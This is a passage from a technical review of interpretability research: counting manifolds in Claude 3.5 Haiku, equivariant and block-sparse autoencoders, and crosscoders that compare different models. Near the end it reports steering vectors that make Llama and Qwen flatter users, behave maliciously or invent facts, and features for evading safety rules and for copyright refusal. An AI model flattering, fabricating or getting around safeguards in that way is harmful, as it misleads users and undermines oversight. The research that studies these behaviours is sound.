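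The last layers mostly write the answer as new content instead of rotating earlier content toward the output. Between layers 8 and 11, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change in activations, while their length grew by a factor of 1.74. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) compared activations in 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters with the output direction of the token each model predicts. Guda kept this direction fixed across layers so that a moving reference could not be mistaken for a change in the activations. The output direction was nearly at right angles to the directions in which activations vary most, so large movements in the residual stream can have little immediate effect on the next token.

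The weights change direction more slowly than the concepts seem to. For Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong and colleagues took the direction that each matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream most strongly, and compared neighbouring layers:

| Matrix | What it does | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Reads what the current token looks for | 0.82 |
| Key | Reads what each token offers as a match | 0.77 |
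| Value | Reads the information that attention moves | 0.13 |
| MLP gate | Reads which MLP neurons to activate | 0.80 |
| MLP up | Reads the values that the gate multiplies | 0.61 |
| Attention output | Writes the result of attention | 0.89 |
| MLP down | Writes the result of the MLP | 0.70 |

Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.01. Most matrices in neighbouring layers therefore read or write along similar leading directions, but these directions could still turn a lot over many layers. If a direction had a similarity of 0.82 from each layer to the next and always turned in a new way, its similarity after six layers would be 0.82⁶, or about 0.30. The measurement also covers only one of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, and a concept may lie mainly along others.

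None of these angles shows what the network gains by moving a representation. For that, researchers need a task whose steps they can follow.

### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a task in text with a fixed line width, like old emails or source code. To continue this text, a model must predict where each line breaks. It receives tokens without character counts, so it must work out how long the current line is, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

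Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose rewrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. All the features in the main study came from a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features, each of which reads a single layer.

Ten of its features track the number of characters since the last line break. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges grow wider as the count rises. For most counts, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the count.

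The researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 to see what the features represent together. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The features divide up the curve, much as ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 divide up the possible orientations of curves in images.

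The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable using only a few dimensions. A straight line would be simpler, but 150 counts on a line must either lie close together, where noise would blur them, or stretch to very long vectors, which the normalisation in each layer would shrink. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A linear formula can still predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model stores the count along a line.

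This compromise leaves a mark that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Directions for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point partly in opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. The formula for the similarity of rotated features in the section on group crosscoders shows why. Suppose points on a circle should resemble only their closest neighbours, but only five dimensions are available, enough for frequencies 0, 1 and 2. With equal weight on each dimension, the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

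c(θ) = 0.2 + 0.4 cos θ + 0.4 cos 2θ

The similarity is 1 at 0°, falls to −0.25 near 105°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°. These ripples come from packing a continuous quantity into few dimensions, which leaves no room for the higher frequencies that would cancel them. A researcher who saw only a list of features might mistake the negative similarities for accidental interference.

The model builds the curve with attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer that each move information between tokens. In the first layer, each important head's output lies along a nearly straight line. A head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it multiplies a token count by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the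 line break, so their outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing two counts by turning one of them

A second curve stores the width of earlier lines, at the tokens that mark line breaks. To compute how close the current line is to its limit, the model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. An attention head does this by applying one matrix to the current token's activation and another to each earlier token's, then taking the dot product of the results. It attends most to the tokens with the highest products.

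Placing the character count and the width on a circle lets the head give its highest score when the two are close. Suppose each character corresponds to 2°, so a count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head turns the count by 10°, the two line up exactly. The same turn works at any width, so the score is always highest when five characters remain. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then give 2,250 with a width of 50 and 6,300 with a width of 140, so the score would not peak where the two were close.

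A single circle is imprecise, because a count of 40, which is off by five characters, would still score cos 10°, or 0.98. If the curve also has a component that turns 12° per character, the same error reduces that component's score to cos 60°, or 0.5. The fast component repeats every 30 characters, but the slow component differs between repeats. This is one advantage of a curve that twists through several dimensions.

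Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that detect when a line is nearing its width limit. One head's weights rotate the curve representing character count so that each count aligns with a slightly larger line width, and the head attends to the previous line break as the limit approaches. A random head in the same layer did not align the count and width curves. The model uses several of these boundary heads, typically about three in a layer, each with a different offset. The first responds similarly when 5 and 17 characters remain, so it cannot distinguish these cases alone, but the heads' combined output takes distinct values across the range.

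The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary based on average activations ranked a random line-break position above a random position without a line break 91% of the time. The errors come partly from the simplified boundary and partly from the model's mistakes about the next word.

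### Changing the count

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these curves. They deleted the space containing the count curve at one early layer and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random dimensions. Deleting the curve's space had a large effect on predictions only when the correct next token was a line break. The same was true of the two-dimensional space for the characters remaining.

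A more precise test changed the count instead of deleting it. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Making this swap within the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the count of characters remaining also changed the prediction. These are strong tests of what the model uses, although the precise replacements come from a single prompt.

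They also predicted that a change to the text could disrupt the count. In lists of changes to source code, where "@@" marks a new starting point, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the line-break prediction, even with the line length unchanged. Most of the 180 character pairs tested lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols. Pairs that diverted the counting heads' attention more tended to have larger effects. This supports the proposed mechanism because the test changes only the text.

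### What the features miss and what the curve leaves out

The ten features describe the count, but a list of them doesn't show that they belong together or in what order. When the line grows from 40 to 60 characters, one feature fades and another appears, as if the model had replaced one concept with another. The comparison with line width also becomes hard to follow, because ten features for each quantity give 100 interactions to examine in a head, whereas the curves can be compared with one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax".

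Such features are also easy to mislabel. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell their roles apart only by measuring them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also found features that peak at particular positions in open models, and reported that automatic labels often failed to describe what these features do. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but some of its results differed from Anthropic's.

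Tiling could also complicate comparisons between models. If a crosscoder divided the same curve differently in each model, it might present the pieces as features exclusive to one model. Within Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve similarly, which is reassuring. But some features split further by line width. Three features all fired at about 20 to 45 characters, but one did so at any line width, one mainly when lines were long, and one mainly near the limit. Multidimensional features might represent the curve as a single unit.

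The curve also has limits as an explanation, because the researchers could draw it only by knowing that the quantity was a character count and measuring it for every token. They had first tried to study the task without features and made little progress. In that attempt, they did not separate the current count from the line width, did not expect the width to appear only at line breaks, and looked for straight lines rather than a curve. They learned what to look for from the crosscoder features.

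A curved shape also doesn't guarantee that the model can make the comparison. The researchers simulated points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel the rest, and these settled into a rippled curve too. The boundary heads use a linear map to slide the model's curve along itself, but in general no linear map can do this to a rippled curve. It is possible for curves built from regular frequencies, and the model's curve is close to this kind. Regular frequencies captured at most 10% less of its variation than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

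The study analyzes the choice of the next word using features alone, because no known quantity orders the possible words along a curve. It also does not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles uncertainty in its count, or deals with a next word that consists of several tokens.

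## Dictionaries with symmetry built in, 2025 to 2026

Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is a single quantity, but it took ten crosscoder features to describe. An ordinary SAE similarly splits one shape into several features if the shape appears at different orientations. Each SAE feature has only one decoder direction, so if the network responds differently when the shape turns, the SAE needs a separate feature for each orientation. Eight shapes at four orientations then take 32 features. In a layer with 16 dimensions, those 32 features also interfere with each other more than eight would, because at most 16 directions can all be at right angles.

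Gorton's group crosscoder also needs a feature for each orientation. In 2025, Erdogan and Lucic introduced equivariant SAEs, which they designed to store each shape only once. They revised their paper in August 2026.

### An invariant dictionary and a separate map

Like any SAE, the method treats the activation a(x) for an image x as a sum of concept directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ. Erdogan and Lucic add the hypothesis that the activations are equivariant, with a single matrix M for each transformation g:

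a(gx) = M a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (M dᵢ)

The strengths fᵢ stay the same, and M changes all the directions. For example, if a quarter turn changes a triangle's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a triangle of strength 2 gives (2, 0) when upright and (0, 2) when turned.

An equivariant SAE therefore has two parts, an invariant dictionary and a matrix M. The dictionary's encoder should produce the same feature activations f for every rotated copy of an image, and its decoder D always reconstructs the activation of one chosen copy, called the canonical copy. M then converts this reconstruction to the orientation of the input. For an input rotated by p quarter turns, the full reconstruction is MᵖDf.

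Erdogan and Lucic train the two parts independently. They fit M by minimising

‖a(gᵖx) − Mᵖ a(x)‖²

and add a second matrix if the group also includes flips. For the dictionary, they tried three losses. Here S is the whole SAE, E is its encoder and x is the canonical copy.

| Name | Loss |
|---|---|
| Canonical | ‖a(x) − S(a(gx))‖² |
| Latent | ‖a(x) − S(a(x))‖² + λ ‖E(a(x)) − E(a(gx))‖² |
| Output | ‖a(x) − S(a(x))‖² + λ ‖S(a(x)) − S(a(gx))‖² |

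The canonical loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the upright activation from a turned one. The latent loss penalises differences between the feature activations of the two copies, and the output loss penalises differences between their reconstructions. Turned images train only the encoder under the latent loss, but both the encoder and the decoder under the other two.

The encoder has two layers instead of the usual one, because earlier work had found that more flexible encoders can give more interpretable features. Another reason is that a second layer can make a feature's response invariant to rotation. Suppose a shape's four orientations lie along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A single layer without an offset computes a dot product, which changes sign after a half turn, so a feature that fires on the upright shape is inactive when the shape is upside down. With two layers, the first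 can compute the positive part of the dot product with each of the four directions, and the second can add the results, giving 1 for every orientation.

A group crosscoder instead stores a block of decoder weights for each transformation. For a layer of 256 numbers, 1,000 features and eight transformations, this takes about 2 million decoder weights. An equivariant SAE uses 256,000, plus 131,000 for two matrices, regardless of the number of transformations in the group. This saving depends on the hypothesis, whereas a group crosscoder learns each block separately and so can describe features that turn in ways no single matrix captures.

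The equivariant SAE also relies on a single canonical orientation for the whole image. If a photograph contains one curve that opens upward and another that opens to the left, no rotation of the image makes both open upward, so the dictionary still needs two curve features.

### Toy data and shapes

The toy model has 16 dimensions and 8, 16, 18 or 32 concepts. Concepts activate at random, about one at a time, and a known matrix transforms the activations, so the hypothesis is true by construction. The test therefore measures only how well each dictionary performs when the hypothesis holds. The baselines were ordinary SAEs, archetypal SAEs (whose features must be weighted averages of real activations) and group crosscoders. Erdogan and Lucic trained the ordinary and archetypal SAEs in two sizes, with either as many features as the equivariant SAE or four times as many.

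The equivariant SAEs had larger reconstruction errors than the baselines, but as the number of concepts grew, they became better at recovering the true directions and detecting which concepts were active. They also used far fewer parameters than the group crosscoders. Erdogan and Lucic plot the group crosscoders' scores but don't print the numbers, so there is no exact figure for the gap in scores.

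Even the equivariant SAEs recovered the concepts imperfectly. In a variant with randomly chosen canonical copies, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.88 with the true ones. With 32 concepts, the best single feature detected a concept with an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45, and the best four features together reached 0.51 to 0.63.

The next test used images with a shape in each quarter, drawn from eight possible shapes. It also tested the hypothesis by measuring how much of the variance in the turned activations the learned matrix explains. The table gives the results for quarter turns and for the galaxy and blood-cell images. The "no change" column shows how well the original activation predicts the turned one, and the last column shows the share of the remaining variance that the matrix explains.

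| Network and images | No change | Learned matrix | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| Galaxy network | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Blood-cell network | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

On the shapes, the learned matrices explain more than 97% of the variance in all three networks, even with flips included. But the vision transformer's activations hardly change when the image rotates, so most of its 98.1% comes from invariance. In the three larger networks, a linear map explains between about a third and two thirds of the change caused by rotation. The hypothesis holds nearly exactly for the two small networks and roughly for the others.

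Erdogan and Lucic then trained classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the shapes from the reconstructions, keeping only the most relevant features. These are F1 scores for quarter turns, averaged over the three networks, with up to eight active features per input:

| Question | Features kept | Ordinary SAE | Four times as wide | Equivariant SAE, canonical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
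| Is this shape present? | 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Is this shape present? | 16 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Is it present at this orientation? | 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Is it present at this orientation? | 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The tables omit the group crosscoder. The best equivariant SAE beat the ordinary and archetypal SAEs in 79 of 80 comparisons across all settings.

However, the orientation questions favour the equivariant SAE. A feature with the same activation at every orientation can't indicate how the shape is turned, yet one such feature scored 0.45. The information must come from the matrix, which Erdogan and Lucic apply as many times as they turned the image. The ordinary SAEs aren't given this information. It is fairer to test whether a shape is present at all, and with 16 features the equivariant SAE has only a small lead on that question.

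### Galaxies, blood cells and reconstruction error

The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on orientation and the classifiers use the feature activations directly, without a matrix. One test sorted 10,000 galaxy images into four classes, and the other sorted 41,906 blood-cell images into 18 types. The equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers in both. On the galaxies, these classifiers matched those that used the network's own activations once they had enough features. The canonical and output losses did better on galaxies, while the latent loss did better on cells.

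The equivariant SAEs generally reconstructed the activations less well than ordinary SAEs in both tests. Among the three equivariant versions for galaxies, the one with the best reconstruction gave the worst classifier. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the dictionary must give every copy the same feature activations, and any error in the matrix adds to the dictionary's own error. Consistent with this, the equivariant SAEs tended to reconstruct better than the baselines in the two small networks, where the matrix is nearly exact.

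Erdogan and Lucic suspect that ordinary SAEs had less useful features because they reduce their error with directions that match no real concept but help to reconstruct unrelated inputs. A small example shows how this can happen. Concepts A and B appear one at a time, each in one of two orientations, which gives four activations of length 1: A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁. The dictionary has two features, only one of which can be active at a time. The activations are at right angles to each other, except that A₀ and B₁ have a cosine similarity of 0.2, as do A₁ and B₀.

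| The two decoder directions | Average squared error | Does one feature detect A? |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between A₀ and A₁; halfway between B₀ and B₁ | 0.5 | Yes |
| Halfway between A₀ and B₁; halfway between A₁ and B₀ | 0.4 | No |

The second dictionary has lower reconstruction error, although each of its features mixes the two concepts. Requiring the same feature activations for A₀ and A₁ rules it out. The invariant features are more useful to a researcher who wants to know what an image contains, so reconstruction error is a misleading basis for choosing between the dictionaries here.

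### Features with more than one dimension

Equivariant SAEs keep one direction per concept by leaving orientation out of the features. A feature that itself records orientation needs at least a plane, as a short argument shows. If turning the image one step leaves a feature on the same line, then M d = c d for some number c. After n steps the image is back where it started, so

Mⁿ d = cⁿ d = d

and cⁿ must be 1. The only real numbers that satisfy this are 1 and, if n is even, −1. A single direction can therefore stay fixed or reverse, but it can't take on three or more different values as the image turns. In a plane, a shape of strength 2 can move from (2, 0) to (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so that the length gives its strength and the angle gives its orientation.

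SAEs handle such planes badly. In experiments with artificial circles, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the decoder directions spread out around the circle, with no natural choice of where they should point. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes a test with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, where doubling the dictionary size roughly doubled the number of directions per circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this tiling, in which features spread out along the curve, from a more compact solution, in which a few features together span the space that contains it. Tiling may also use up features that could have represented rarer concepts, according to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025).

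How many directions tiling takes depends on the accuracy required. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound for a concept that fills part of a d-dimensional space. If at most k directions can be active at once, with k less than d, the dictionary needs at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where t is the length of the activation, ε is the largest error allowed and C is a constant. On a full circle with one active direction, an error of 10% requires 32 directions if feature activations can't be negative, and an error of 5% requires 63. In three dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by four.

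The L1 penalty encourages tiling even when a few directions would be enough. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructing the point (0.71, 0.71) incurs a penalty of 1.41λ. Adding a direction toward that point reduces the penalty to λ.

A block-sparse dictionary avoids the need for tiling by giving each feature several numbers and several decoder directions, which together form a block. *Structuring Sparsity* tests three versions. Two of them compute all the numbers, which can be negative, and keep the k blocks with the greatest length. A block's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is. On artificial data made of circles, spheres and similar shapes, single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE.

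Blocks also reduce the number of bits needed to record which features are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 20 separate directions out of 2,000 takes about 158. In DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available. The block that held InceptionV1's curves at every orientation used more, because its first three frequencies accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance and each frequency takes up two dimensions.

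These results are better than earlier attempts would suggest. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* also grouped features in pairs, but found several groups for each circle. It also found many features for the months and weekdays in GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi had more success with months in the language model Mistral 7B, where one group contained the whole ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, their method identified the members of concept families more accurately than an SAE of matched size, but reconstructed the activations less well.

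Blocks can also split a concept between them, as Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They tested blocks on 128 artificial concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved. The best-matching block explained 77% of a concept's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best SAE feature and up to 65% for SAE features grouped after training. But some curved concepts were divided between two blocks, usually at nearly right angles to each other, even when there were exactly as many blocks as concepts. With a new selection rule that prevents similar blocks from being active together, the share of curved concepts that a block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

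### Block crosscoders

Jerpelea and Ananthram extended the design to crosscoders. For models A and B, a block crosscoder computes

z = Π(E_A a_A + E_B a_B)

â_A = Σ_g D_A,g z_g and â_B = Σ_g D_B,g z_g

where Π keeps the k longest blocks and z_g holds the numbers in block g, which both models share. In principle, a crosscoder of this kind can match a whole curve in one model with a whole curve in another. The block has to be large enough, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking curve needs six dimensions, and Jerpelea and Ananthram mostly used three.

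Having several numbers per block also allows a new kind of error, in which one block holds a concept found only in model A and a different concept found only in model B. For example, if a block has two numbers, model A's decoder could multiply the first by the direction u and ignore the second, while model B's decoder multiplies the second by the direction v and ignores the first.

| Concepts present | Block | Model A's reconstruction | Model B's reconstruction |
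|---|---|---|---|
| A's concept at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2u | 0 |
| B's concept at strength 3 | (0, 3) | 0 | 3v |
| Both | (2, 3) | 2u | 3v |

Every reconstruction is perfect, although the two concepts are unrelated. An ordinary crosscoder feature has only one activation value for both models, so it could represent both concepts accurately only if they always occurred together in the same proportion.

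Merging saves a block in the dictionary and, when both concepts are present, one of the k places. It also makes decoder norms misleading. The block in the example looks shared because its norms are equal in the two models, but both of its concepts are exclusive. The L1 penalty causes the opposite error by making shared concepts look exclusive. To detect merging, a researcher would have to check whether the two decoders use the same numbers within the block.

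To test whether this happens in training, Jerpelea and Ananthram created artificial data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. The block crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to A in the same block as one exclusive to B. They point out that sharing a block works especially well when the two concepts together need no more dimensions than the block has. For example, a three-dimensional block can hold a line from one model and a circle from the other.

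Their remedy is to divide the blocks into three pools before training, one for shared concepts and one for each model. They fix model B's decoder at zero for A's pool, and vice versa. This made merging much rarer in the artificial data, but it can't rule it out, because blocks in the shared pool still have two unrestricted decoders.

They then trained a crosscoder of this kind on layer 10 of DINO and of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. The crosscoder had 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINO's activations and 66% in CLIP's. To check what it had learned, they used firing patterns to match its blocks with those of block-sparse dictionaries trained on each model alone.

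| | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches in the shared pool | 26% | 62% |
| Matches in DINO's pool | 73% | 5% |
| Matches in CLIP's pool | 1% | 33% |

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the single-model dictionaries for DINO and CLIP directly and found that truly private blocks were rare. Most of DINO's matched blocks are in its own pool, but this isn't evidence that CLIP lacks those concepts, because blocks in that pool have no CLIP decoder regardless of the data. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual concepts are a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover.

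## Different architectures and small fine-tuning changes, 2026

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two language models from different developers by reserving part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. Other work from the same year dealt with pairs of models that remain almost identical after a small amount of fine-tuning.

### Matching tokens between unrelated models

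A base model and its fine-tuned version have activations of the same width, split text into the same tokens and use similar coordinates. Unrelated models may have none of this in common.

Different widths are the easiest problem to solve, because a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each site. One site can have 4,096 numbers and the other 2,880. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale both models' activations to the same median length, which for this pair is √((4,096 + 2,880)/2), or about 59. They also exclude from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch, because some of Qwen's were ten times the median.

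Separate decoders also allow the two models to have different coordinates. But the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions then no longer shows whether they match, as with any separately trained models.

Tokenisers take more work. One model may read "1989" as a single token while another reads "198" and then "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together:

1. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If it matches, pair the two activations.
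2. If it doesn't, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again.
3. When the texts match, pair the activations at the last token on each side.

Here the method pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9". It assumes that attention has already brought the meaning of "198" into the "9" token. It aligned about 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models. Most of the failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji.

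### A dictionary in three parts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first trained an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. It produced no features that were clearly exclusive to one model. Even among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, Llama's share of the decoder norms averaged only 0.89.

Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Only A's features and the shared ones can read or reconstruct A's activations, and likewise for B:

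â_A = D_A f_A + S_A f_S

â_B = D_B f_B + S_B f_S

Here f_A, f_B and f_S are the activations of the three sets of features, and D and S are their decoders. A feature in A's set has a norm of exactly zero in model B. It can't reduce B's error, so training doesn't push it to become a shared feature. The main version had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.

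Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 256 dimensions and 2,048 known concepts, including 102 that were exclusive to one model, 51 for each. They applied a random linear map and a shift to the concept directions in model B to imitate different coordinates. They compared the design with an ordinary crosscoder and with one that had designated shared features, the earlier remedy for competition from shared concepts.

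The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. In most settings, the dedicated design had a higher false-positive rate. Some of its supposedly exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

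On the real models, the dedicated and ordinary crosscoders both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their features were equally easy to interpret. Reserving features therefore didn't make the dictionary worse overall.

### Carrying directions from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared features match the two models correctly by using them to translate steering vectors. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user too. Vectors for malicious behaviour and inventing facts also transferred.

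The flattery vector's highest cosine similarity with any of the dictionary's features was 0.38, so it was not simply one of them. If the ten directions were at right angles to one another, they would account for about 62% of the vector's squared length. The transfer is good evidence that many shared features are matched correctly, though the results are example responses rather than measured success rates.

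To test the exclusive features, they needed a method that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, as in model stitching, and used it to carry a feature's decoder direction into the other model. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, using three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Anthropic's Claude rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is

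exclusivity = 6 − similarity

One feature scored 5, the maximum. It made Llama talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Another, which made both models fixate on the word "problem", scored 1. Features from the dedicated sets scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided features, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both crosscoders.

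The score is better for comparing the two designs than for judging a single feature. Qwen can surely represent floating islands, so a score of 5 may mean only that the linear map gave the wrong direction. The paper's formula also adds the map's constant offset to each translated direction. A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel out. If the code also adds the offset, it shifts every translated feature in the same direction, which could make shared features look exclusive.

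### Political alignment and copyright refusal

One feature in Qwen's set concerns the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the feature made Qwen defend the government in the style of propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. In Llama's set, a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim that the country is superior.

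Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the two main features on 30 prompts each. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five dedicated crosscoders they trained on this pair, and the American one in four. The ordinary crosscoder produced only a broad version of the Chinese Communist Party feature, and 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive to Qwen than that one.

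They also compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. One feature in GPT-OSS controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to recite copyrighted texts, though it mostly made up the words.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research, but they did not know about the copyright mechanism beforehand. The copyright mechanism is therefore better evidence that the method can reveal unexpected differences.

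### Reserved features that fill up anyway

Researchers choose how many features to reserve for each model, so that number doesn't measure how many exclusive concepts the model has. Nothing in the loss rewards leaving a reserved feature unused, and an extra term revives dead ones. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts and 100 reserved features, the remaining 49 features can still lower the loss by representing something that both models share.

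This seems to have happened with Llama and Qwen. Claude flagged some of the reserved features as possibly important for safety, and the same subjects dominated on both sides:

| | Qwen's set | Llama's set |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still in use after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| In use and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Flagged for violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
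| Flagged for sexual content | 46 | 141 |
| Flagged for hacking | 51 | 35 |

Both sets also contain features for medical misinformation and for attempts to get around safety rules. A random sample of features with the maximum exclusivity score included features for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and a web programming framework in Qwen. Both models probably represent all four subjects.

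The restricted encoders may produce some of the duplicates, through a form of latent decoupling. Suppose Qwen represents French on only half of the texts where Llama does. An ordinary crosscoder can cover the other half with a Llama-exclusive feature, because its encoder reads both models. A dedicated Llama feature reads only Llama, whose activations may look the same on both halves. If so, the simplest accurate description is one French feature in each model's set.

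Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features in the reserved sets do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They suggest that the models may carry out the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. They call a direction "exclusive" if it has no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept. They recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering tests.

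The evidence is stronger for the political features than for the rest, because neither model's set contained the other's political feature and the steering effects were specific to one model. This evidence comes from those tests, not from the features' place in the dictionary. Researchers could train the same design on two copies of one model, or on two models that differ only in their random seed, to find out how many reserved features get used even when there is no real difference between the models.

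*SharedSAE* (2026), which builds one dictionary for several language models, describes a design from vision research that tests sharing more directly. For each batch, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces the features, and each model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from them. A feature that helps to reconstruct Qwen's activations from Llama's alone must carry information present in both.

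### A mixture of experts and a dense model

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, whereas in a dense model every token uses the whole MLP. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared the two designs in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same one billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories, with the same number of parameters active per token, and trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer.

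An ordinary crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But the angle between the directions is weak evidence for this, because the two models don't have a common coordinate system.

The researchers' best version combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and explained about 87% of the variance. Shared features use one direction for both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but is an odd restriction for models with different architectures. This may be why the usual low penalty on these features gave poor reconstructions and had to be raised to about 0.7 times the ordinary penalty.

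| | Number of features | How often they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts only | 910 | More often than shared features |
| Dense model only | 3,226 | Less often than shared features |
| Shared | 18,940 | |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture learns fewer but more specialised features. The counts support the claim that it learns fewer, at least for this pair, but the firing rates do not support the claim that they are more specialised. A specialised feature should fire rarely, and the dense model's exclusive features fired more rarely than the mixture's. The researchers did not examine what any of the features represent.

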